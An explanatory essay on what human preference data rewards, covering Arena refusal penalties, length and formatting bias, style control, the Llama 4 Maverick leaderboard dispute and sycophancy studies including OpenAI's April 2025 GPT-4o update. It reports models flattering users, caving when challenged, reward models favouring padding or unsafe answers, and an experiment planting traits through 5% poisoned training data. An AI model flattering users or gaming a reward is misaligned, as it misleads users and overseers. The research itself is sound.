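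Some choices are close to random, so no method could predict all of them. The team trained an ordinary reward model on each dataset as a practical ceiling. They took one pair that response A won and one that it lost, and scored the reward model and the features by how often each gave A a higher chance of winning in the pair it won. Guessing would score 0.5. On Arena, the reward model scored 0.716 and the features scored 0.700. Averaged over five datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, the team found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal that embeddings can predict.

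The features predict raters' choices less well in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker data. They scored 0.587 there against the reward model's 0.789, which is only 30% of the reward model's gain over chance. This may be partly because raters' liking for a quality depends on the prompt, which the features leave out. Using the same data, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that a few simple measures, including length, refusal and toxicity, each had a weak effect alone but mattered more in combination. Claims about what HH-RLHF's raters wanted therefore need more caution than claims about Arena's voters.

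Some of Community Alignment's raters explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations, so they provide a separate check on its features. An AI judge compared 5,000 explanations with the four features active in each pair and found at least one match for 60.4%. With four inactive features picked at random, the figure was 33.3%. The matching was lenient, however, because only the topic had to be right. An explanation praising a discussion of AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The result is good evidence that the features pick out things raters noticed, but it doesn't show whether the raters liked those things.

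The procedure can also be applied to AI judges, and *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses a very similar one to analyze their choices.

### Asking a model to guess the rules

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had already tried a more direct approach, asking a language model what rule would explain a choice. In Anthropic's constitutional method, developers write down principles and a model uses them to judge responses. Findeis's team did the reverse, starting with judgements and looking for a constitution, a short list of principles, that would let a model reproduce as many of those judgements as possible.

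Their program gives a model one pair and the rater's choice, and the model proposes principles such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles from the thousands proposed and keeps one from each group. A model then applies every remaining principle to every pair, voting for response A, response B or "not relevant". The program discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs and ranks the rest by their correct votes minus their incorrect ones. The top few become the constitution.

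The hardest test used human judgements from the AlpacaEval dataset, with every label reversed so that the worse response counted as the better one. Without a constitution, an AI judge agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time. A constitution drawn from only 65 pairs raised this to 66% on pairs that weren't used to write it, so the program had found rules that the judge did not follow by default.

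A principle can reproduce raters' choices without being the reason they made them. If the more polite response in every pair were also the longer one, "choose the polite response" and "choose the long response" would predict the same choices, and no test on that dataset could distinguish them. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions can fit the same data and that raters may have had none of them in mind.

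Movva and colleagues compared their autoencoder method with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of the autoencoder's 50 features significantly predicted raters' choices, against 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. They designed this comparison themselves, and Inverse Constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF when a single regression included both sets of features. Its principles tend to be broad, such as answering the question with specifics. It can also work with very little data, and its developers used it to write separate constitutions for two Arena users who had cast 9 and 12 votes. But on Arena as a whole, it missed the strongest norm that the autoencoder found.

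### Refusals on Arena

Arena voters dislike refusals. A response that refuses the user's request loses 31 points in win rate, so it wins roughly 35% of the time and its rival 65%. Responses that avoid sexual or intimate role-play lose 14 points. This second effect remained among pairs with no explicit refusal, so explicit refusals alone don't explain it.

The team read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that voters overwhelmingly chose the model that complied with a toxic request over the one that correctly refused. In some cases, it is debatable whether refusing was correct. One user asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who burps and calls her memories of her mysteriously vanished companions "juicy". One model wrote the scene, and the other declined because the scene implied harmful acts. A voter who prefers the first response may just like black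 comedy. Other examples involve sexual material that is much harder to defend.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, found the same dislike of refusals by another method. They gave an AI model a fixed list of traits and asked which of two Arena responses showed each trait more. They scored each trait by multiplying its chance-corrected agreement with the voters by the share of pairs in which the responses differed on that trait. Refusing to answer scored −0.05, which is consistent with the loss of 31 points. If random answering would agree with the voters half the time, a gap of −31 points equals a chance-corrected agreement of −0.31. The refusal feature was active in 16% of pairs, and −0.31 × 0.16 is about −0.05. The two teams used overlapping data, so this match supports the measurement but does not show that people elsewhere also dislike refusals.

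Outright refusals may do even worse. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons and separated ethical refusals from technical ones. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) reports that, in Pasch's data, ethical refusals cut the win rate from 36% to 8%. The effect may look smaller in the autoencoder study because its feature also covers milder reluctance. The feature was active in 16% of pairs, but an AI judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%.

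These figures don't prove that the refusal itself caused the lost votes, because refusals also tend to be less informative and may sound preachy. Kireyev came closer to isolating the cause. Models respond with some randomness, so the same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer a nearly identical one, and he compared what users did next. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and conversation log that he could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. In one of those six, he thinks persistent users were retrying the request the model had just refused, so sending another message is not always a sign of satisfaction.

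How a model refuses also matters. In a user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. How the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while the user's intent explained almost none. Some Arena votes against refusals may therefore be reactions to bluntness, which a developer could reduce without making the model comply.

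It also matters who judges a refusal, and on Arena the voter is the person who wrote the prompt. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) accounts for this by jointly modelling whether a user writes a risky prompt and which response the user then prefers. The 31-point penalty comes largely from people who had just seen a model refuse their own request, so it does not represent the public's view of what AI should refuse.

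### Norms that conflict between datasets

Raters in HH-RLHF tend to have the opposite preference. A response that goes along with a violent or illegal request loses 14 points in that dataset. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, a response that fulfills a harmful request loses 34. Some of this difference may come from the task, since for many of the HH-RLHF labels, raters were asked which response was more harmful, and Anthropic then reversed their answers.

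The table shows some of the effects Movva and colleagues found in five of the datasets, measured in points of win rate with length held constant.

| Dataset | More likely to win | Less likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | headings, lists and bold text (+19) | refusing the request (−31) |
| HH-RLHF | a neutral tone without profanity (+14) | going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | a neutral tone without partisan language (+9) | declining to give a view on a controversial topic (−14) |
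| Community Alignment | concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | stressing sustainability (−34) |
| Reddit | informal language or slang (+7) | brief replies without substance (−12) |

PRISM's raters seem to want a model to discuss a controversial subject without taking sides. A response loses 8 points for asserting definite opinions, 18 for giving no real information about Israel and Palestine, and 32 for answering only "yes". Findeis and colleagues tested a related rule, to choose the response that puts neutrality ahead of information. Where the rule applied, it matched 58% of the choices in PRISM but only 41% on Arena, so by this measure Arena's voters tend to choose against neutrality. The rule combines two qualities, though, and the autoencoder study suggests that PRISM's raters like neutrality but dislike a lack of information.

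Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features don't match exactly across datasets. For a fairer comparison, the team wrote one list of features and had an AI model mark them on 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Some norms still had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and Arena and hurt it in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that dwells on bad consequences helps on Reddit and hurts in Community Alignment. Informality helps on Arena, while in PRISM it has the largest negative effect of any feature on the list. Findeis and colleagues also found that PRISM's raters favour politer and less casual language than Arena's voters do.

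Reddit is unusual in this group because its "responses" are comments written by people and its "raters" are readers who upvote them. Thousands of readers may upvote a joke that is no use to the person who asked for advice. Yet developers can train on upvotes as if they were judgements of an assistant's answers, and many combine several preference datasets in one training run.

Combining preference datasets can produce a norm that none of the raters hold. In Arena, refusals lose 31 points, while in HH-RLHF, going along with a bad request loses 14. If the second figure is roughly treated as a gain of 14 for refusing, an equal mix of pairs from the two datasets gives refusals an average loss of about 8 points, a mild dislike that fits neither group. A reward model might partly avoid this by learning which kinds of prompt come from which dataset, but it would then learn two policies on refusals.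 Developers would do better to decide which policy the model should follow before mixing the data.

### When a feature is mistaken for a norm

In Community Alignment, stressing sustainability carries a 34-point penalty, one of the largest in the study. The raters probably want responses to stay on topic rather than dislike environmentalism, since 75% of them describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When one user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, the winning response suggests a black tuxedo with a crisp white shirt, while the losing one puts sustainability first and recommends renting or buying second-hand. Another user wants help building a website and gets advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. The model that wrote these responses had been asked to express different values, and it brought up the environment where no user had asked about it.

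A reward model trained on these choices may learn the wrong lesson. If few of the prompts concern the environment, it could learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in an answer to someone who wants to cut the emissions from heating a house. The same risk exists in HH-RLHF, where a response loses 14 points for expressing uncertainty or deflecting. Raters may only have wanted a useful answer where one was possible, but a model could learn never to admit doubt. Movva and colleagues consider correlations worth knowing about even when they do not explain people's choices, because a model can still learn from them.

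The feature labels can also be misleading. In PRISM, a feature described as avoiding personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone loses 8 points, while one described as a neutral, impersonal tone without first-person opinions gains 5. The smaller effect may be noise, or the two features may differ in a way that the short descriptions miss. Finding out requires reading the underlying pairs, as the team recommends.

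All these results concern subjective conversations in English. The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness could dominate raters' choices on them and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The table therefore doesn't show how much raters value correctness when a question has a right answer.

A dataset's coefficient is also an average over its raters, so the norm it describes can be wrong for some of them. Community Alignment's raters generally prefer lists to prose, with an average coefficient of −0.37 for prose. But the team estimates that individual raters' coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.42, and that 18% of raters prefer prose.

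### Overruling the voters

Once researchers know which pairs reflect a norm, they can change the labels. The team took the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the labels so that the refusal became the preferred response. They then trained one reward model on the original labels and others on versions with up to 1,000 swaps, and tested them on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models.

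The model trained on the original votes chose the right response in only 8.9% of the safety questions, where guessing would give 25%, because it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. After 1,000 swaps the figure rose to 46.2%, a large improvement for a small edit but still less than half. Performance in other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change measurably. The experiment tested only the reward model, so it does not show how a chatbot trained with it would behave.

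Recalculating the leaderboard scores with the 1,000 swapped votes moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. In chess ratings, a 112-point lead corresponds to winning about 66% of games. A developer choosing a model for a school would probably prefer the new ranking, but it no longer reflects what Arena's visitors chose. It also treats the refusal as the right response in every swapped pair, including any in which the user only wanted a tasteless joke.

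Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied ways to discourage an unwanted norm without reversing anybody's vote. They too use sparse autoencoders to find concepts that separate preferred from rejected responses before training begins. A developer can then subtract a penalty from the reward, so that a response scoring r becomes

r′ = r − λs

where s measures how strongly the response shows the unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. Another option is to add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait. The model can then attribute the trait to the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit, and developers remove the instruction when training is over.

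To test these methods, they planted traits such as overconfidence in the responses to 5% of the prompts in Dolci, a widely used open dataset. This was enough to make a model display the trait, and both methods substantially reduced it. Deleting the words that expressed the trait worked less reliably for broad traits, which are spread through a whole response. Training on the original Dolci preference data, with nothing planted in it, also made a model easier to talk into breaking its safety rules.

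## How raters weigh accuracy, length and style

An overall verdict doesn't record why the rater preferred one response to the other. One way to model it is as a weighted sum:

V = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

Each q is the response's score for one quality, such as accuracy or clarity, and each w is the weight the rater gives that quality. The rater tends to choose the response with the higher total. The feature regressions of Movva and colleagues likewise add a feature's effect to the effect of length.

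The weights given to accuracy, clarity and brevity can change which response scores higher. In the earlier example of two explanations of a doctor's letter, response A was short and clear but wrongly told the user that her mother could stop taking her tablets, while B was accurate but long-winded. Suppose a rater gives A 1 out of 5 for accuracy, 5 for clarity and 5 for brevity, and gives B 5, 3 and 1 (all these numbers are invented). With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the dangerous response, A, scores higher, with 3.4 to B's 3.2. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, B scores higher, with 3.5 to A's 3.0.

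### When one fault decides the verdict

Many people would say that A's advice about the tablets rules it out, however well A is written. Under this rule, a response with a serious fault loses to one without, and other qualities count only if neither response has such a fault. In a weighted sum, good enough writing can make up for any fault. OpenAI's guide for InstructGPT combined the two approaches by allowing trade-offs except on high-stakes subjects.

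The two models usually predict the same choice, because in a weighted sum a fault with a very large weight also decides nearly every verdict. To tell them apart, researchers would have to leave the serious fault in a response and improve everything else about it. Each improvement should win the response more votes if raters use a weighted sum, but make no difference if the fault alone decides.

Some evidence suggests that raters don't treat every ordinary factual error as decisive. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. If any factual error were decisive, they would have been rated lower. Raters might still treat dangerous errors as decisive, since they could see them as a different kind of fault.

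Wu and Aji also collected a separate rating for each quality. This improved the language models' evaluations, particularly on factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to the crowdworkers' evaluations. A separate accuracy score does not help raters who haven't noticed the error.

### When a preference for length is a bias

Bias is a systematic gap between the weight a feature has in raters' verdicts and the weight that a stated standard gives it:

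bias = actual weight − warranted weight

A preference is a bias only relative to some standard. An Arena visitor who enjoys long answers breaks no rule by voting for them, but those votes are biased if a hospital uses them to find the model that gives the most accurate information.

Under most standards, raters should reward information rather than length, though longer answers often contain more information. If someone asks how to remove a wine stain, a longer answer that warns against using bleach on wool should be preferred. A rater who prefers an answer that is longer only because it restates the question and adds a closing summary has made a mistake. If the user asked for a single sentence, raters should treat extra length as a fault.

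This makes a bias towards length hard to measure. In an invented example, the standard gives 0.6 for each useful fact and nothing for length, and every 100 extra words contain half a useful fact on average. A rater who applied this standard perfectly would favour the longer answer by 0.30 for every 100 extra words. Researchers who recorded only length and choices could mistake this for bias. If real raters favoured longer answers by 0.40 for every 100 extra words, only 0.10 of that would be bias. Researchers can't count useful facts this precisely, so they have tried asking raters about individual faults and rewriting responses to change one quality at a time.

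### What ten kinds of error cost a response

In an early attempt to recover raters' weights, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, drew up a list of ten errors that any response should avoid:

- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- going beyond a chatbot's scope, for instance by offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
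- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevance
- factual errors
- misrepresenting material in the prompt, which they called inconsistency
- self-contradiction

The researchers collected 900 responses to prompts for news article summaries, product descriptions and task instructions. Four now-obsolete models wrote most of the responses, and the rest were human-written reference texts. One group of crowdworkers marked which errors each response contained. A separate group scored the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

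The team then used a Lasso regression to predict the overall scores from the errors. Lasso sets an error's weight to zero if the error adds little to the prediction. The remaining weights estimate how much each error lowers the score. Six of the ten errors kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones.

Harmful content had zero weight in the regression, but this is little evidence of how seriously raters take it. The errors with zero weight each occurred in fewer than nine of the 900 responses (under 1%). Even if every rater had given harmful responses the lowest possible score, the regression could have failed to detect the effect. Ordinary preference data can therefore fail to show a rule that raters apply to grave faults, because such faults are rare in it.

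The small weight on factual errors may also be too low, because it depends on crowdworkers having marked the errors correctly. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to spot, but 0.64 for factual errors, which take work to check. If these crowdworkers missed errors or marked correct statements as wrong, the regression would underestimate how much the second group cared about the errors they noticed.

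To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced a response with one the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced response below the other one in the pair more than 97% of the time. Irrelevance nearly always decided the rating, but it would also do so if raters were adding up weighted scores for each quality, since the misplaced responses were no better written than usual.

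Crowdworkers marked the misplaced responses as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression of the whole response and let it influence their judgement of each error. When the crowdworkers who had looked for errors also gave overall scores, those scores were more closely related to nearly every error than the scores of people who had never seen the list. Adding a checklist to the rating form may therefore change how much weight raters give to each error, which is what the checklist was meant to measure.

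### Assertive responses and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to write cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 responses without seeing these instructions. The researchers checked 300 responses themselves for each type of error, to estimate the actual number of errors. They left out refusals, which the cautious instruction had raised from 3.5% to 24% of responses.

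The table shows the share of responses that each group marked as containing a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors about a fifth as often as the researchers when there was no hidden instruction, and less than a tenth as often when the responses were assertive. Their marks also put the five groups in the wrong order, with the cautious responses as the least accurate and the assertive ones as the most accurate. The researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious responses, possibly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Complexity had no significant effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers reported.

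The researchers' figures are rough. The researchers knew what the experiment was about, and the 300 responses were spread over five instructions, about 60 each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three responses. But the gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers is far too large to be explained by these problems. Lack of time was probably part of the reason for it. The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid £0.60 per pair of responses and earned a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

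Overall scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Assertiveness could raise scores because raters may enjoy it, and it may hide errors they would have marked down. The effect could also run the other way, with raters seeing a response as more assertive because it is good. The researchers found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, but the models differed in other ways too, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

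### From a slight preference to much longer responses

Hosking and colleagues also found that overall scores rose with length until responses became repetitive. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when developers train a model on such preferences. In one of their datasets, WebGPT, people compared long answers to open-ended questions and preferred the longer answer only slightly more often, 55.7% of the time.

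Training made the preference much stronger. When the reward model scored eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72. After RLHF, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). When the team compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. This figure is uncertain because few responses from before training were as long as those from after it. In another run, a stronger penalty kept the model closer to its starting point. The gain was much smaller, and 15% of it remained.

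Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On the WebGPT questions, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. AI judges made these comparisons, and they may have favoured longer responses. But choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those responses were longer on average than the length-trained model's. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that it made the responses more descriptive.

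The reward models probably relied on length because little else in the data was easy to learn. Most of their predictions had low confidence, and the high-confidence ones, including those that were wrong, usually favoured the longer response. Balancing the lengths in the WebGPT data removed this correlation, but it also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

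### Changing one quality at a time

None of this shows whether raters like length itself or the information that comes with it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by rewriting responses. They used a language model to lengthen each response, aiming to change nothing else, and then to shorten the result. Raters compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should have been present in both. The team did the same for lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery, with 100 pairs for each. Three people judged every pair, and the team used the majority judgment.

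The raters preferred the shorter version, choosing the longer one in only 33.7% of pairs, while four reward models scored the longer one higher 60.1% of the time. The team dropped ties and split votes, leaving 89 length pairs and a margin of error of about ten points, so the raters' preference is clear. The prompts came from Arena, where longer responses tend to win. This is probably because Arena's voters are partly rewarding the extra information in longer responses, and people dislike extra words that add nothing. The raters in this study also had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them read more carefully than Arena visitors do.

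Jargon had a similar pattern. Raters chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, however, responses with jargon had beaten responses without it 54.4% of the time. Experts use technical terms, so jargon in ordinary data may be a sign of a better answer even if readers would prefer less of it.

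Lists were different, because raters liked them even when the content stayed the same. The reward models favoured the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and the raters did so about as often. In the training data, a response with a list beat one without it 65.5% of the time. The study's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be, which may only be a misprint but makes the result for lists harder to check. Movva and colleagues also found an advantage for formatted responses on Arena. This preference is a bias only if the standard gives layout less weight than raters do. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, but they can break up an argument whose parts depend on one another.

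The vagueness test used technical questions about language processing, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves. They preferred specific answers, while the reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time. The researchers' preferences are weaker evidence about ordinary raters, who might not notice that a broad answer in an unfamiliar field contains little information.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which a padded, jargon-filled or vague response was marked as the worse one. The share of pairs in which the models scored the longer version higher fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, closer to the 33.7% in which raters preferred it. But when they trained against length alone, the models' disagreement with raters on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. A reward model can therefore favour longer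 responses about as often as people do and still disagree with them about which pairs the longer response should win. Replacing the reward model with an AI judge wouldn't remove the problem, since Feuer et al. (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that AI judges put style ahead of factuality and safety.

People's liking for lists in AI responses may not extend to writing in general. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit with other answers to the same questions. Answers with more votes tended to be more emotional and expressive, and contained slightly less explicit reasoning. Language models asked to write more engaging answers instead added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Votes measure popularity, so they don't show which answers were most useful to the person who asked.

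### Style control

Rewriting every response would be impractical on a public leaderboard with millions of votes. Arena introduced a statistical correction instead, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. It adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

As before, a and b are the two models' scores and σ is the logistic function. The four z's are the differences between the responses in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Each γ is the weight of one difference, estimated from the votes together with the models' scores. A model's score then reflects only the wins that its style does not predict.

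Each difference is a proportion of the two responses' total. For length, it is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which is then rescaled. Before rescaling, responses of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, and responses of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33, though the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, because longer responses also contain more lists.

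In an invented example of the correction, model A's raw score is 0.30 higher than model B's, so A should win 1 / (1 + e^(−0.30)), or 57%, of their comparisons. A usually writes longer responses, and the regression attributes 0.25 of the gap to length. That leaves 0.05, so A should win 1 / (1 + e^(−0.05)), or 51%, of comparisons between responses of equal length. On the chess scale, its lead shrinks from 52 points to 9.

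The effect on the real August 2024 leaderboard was considerable, although the top model stayed first. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Other leaderboards have since adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Arena still publishes a style-controlled ranking of text models. Its staff added a recent Gemini model to the published data after andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that it was missing.

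### Whether the correction removes too much

The main objection to style control is that it can remove credit for real quality. LMSYS acknowledged this when it introduced the method. If a model explains its reasoning on a hard question, the explanation makes the response both longer and better, and the regression cannot separate the two effects. In the invented example, suppose that 0.15 of the 0.25 attributed to length came from useful explanation. A's fair lead would then be 0.20, for a win rate of 55%, which is smaller than its raw lead but larger than its controlled one.

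Bharadwaj and colleagues' results strengthen this objection. If people dislike padding when the content stays the same, much of the weight on length in Arena's votes probably reflects content. The correction also applies the same weight to every prompt, although readers may welcome a long answer when they ask for a travel plan and find one annoying when they ask how to spell a word.

Which score to use depends on the decision. The raw ranking shows what visitors chose, which matters to a company that will offer a model to similar users without changing how it writes. A company that plans to tell its model to be brief has more reason to use the controlled ranking, though shorter responses may also lose useful content. A randomised experiment would be better than either ranking, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run some.

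Style control can also remove too little, because it adjusts only for the features on its list. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to the list, using an AI model to sort responses into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%, before any adjustment for other differences. Very negative responses beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. In a regression with all the features, a very positive tone had a weight of 0.029 and a neutral one −0.026. The number of emojis had almost no effect, at −0.004, while length still had a much larger weight, at 0.238.

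### The Llama 4 Maverick case

The same month, a dispute over one of Meta's models showed what a company can gain by tuning a model for votes. Meta's launch announcement advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, but Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was customised "to optimize for human preference". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted both statements on his blog.

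LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons so that people could judge for themselves. The model's responses were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then added the public version, which ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for "conversationality".

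Style may not explain the whole fall to 32nd place, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence, having found that the experimental version dropped in the ranking once they adjusted for length, formatting, emojis and tone. Given the weights they estimated, its length and cheerfulness probably won it more votes than its emojis did.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena had no specific rule against testing customised models, and that the word "Experimental" was in the model's name. But Meta had not told readers of the leaderboard that the score belonged to a model they couldn't download. LMArena responded by changing its policies to require fair and reproducible evaluations. Those policies can stop a company from advertising one model with another's score, but a company can still tune the model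 it releases to write in the way voters reward.

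## Flattery and errors that raters do not catch

A rater can approve a bad response because they like its flattery or because they miss its errors. In the example of the doctor's letter, response A wrongly told the user that her mother could stop taking her tablets. Suppose A had also praised the user for being a devoted daughter. One rater might choose A because the compliment was pleasant, although the instructions give compliments no weight. Another might care only about accuracy and still choose A because nothing in it looked wrong.

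Pointing out the error often shows a developer whether a rater missed it or was swayed by a compliment. A rater who missed it will change the verdict, while one who enjoyed the compliment may not. A clearer rule might lead raters to favor flattering responses less, but it will not help those who cannot recognize when a response breaks it.

### Agreement in preference data

By 2021, researchers suspected that training on human approval could make models sycophantic, meaning they agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in real preference data. They first showed that five assistants were sycophantic. When a user questioned its correct answers, Claude 1.3, now obsolete, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

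The team then had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker data, on 23 features, such as how truthful, assertive or empathetic they were. They used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response won. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthful responses also won more often, other things being equal.

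This result does not show that the crowdworkers liked flattery, because a response that matches the user's beliefs is not flattery if the user is right. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two cases. An AI grader judged whether each claim a user made was valid, then placed each response on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test examples.

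In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and on Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

The gap depended on what the user had claimed. For valid factual claims, where agreeing is correct, it was a little over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and 23.4 in Arena, while in Community Alignment the less agreeable response had a slight advantage. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the Arena result fits the idea that people who describe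 their own quarrels to a chatbot like to hear that they were right. Arena's gap also widened with the stakes, from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did, while the gap in HH-RLHF shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters have no general preference for agreement that could explain sycophancy by itself. That seems right, but even a slight preference can matter because training can amplify it, as Singhal and colleagues found with response length.

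Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that two forms of it increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, but some was present before that stage. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a small model trained with AI judges whose scoring guides stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with guides that played those values down. Replacing human raters with AI judges therefore does not remove the problem. Inappropriate agreement also depends on the prompt. Adding a profile of the user just before the question raised it by 7 points across 14 finished models.

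### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o updates with reinforcement learning, it used several reward signals to score each response for qualities such as correctness, safety, compliance with the Model Spec, and whether users liked it. The weight on each signal shaped the model's behaviour.

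The April update added a signal based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI had reason to think this signal would be useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

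Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. The primary signal gives a frank response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the frank response scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.66. At 40%, the frank response scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.72. The order reverses at about 29%, so several changes that each shift the balance slightly could together make the model flatter people, even if none would do so alone.

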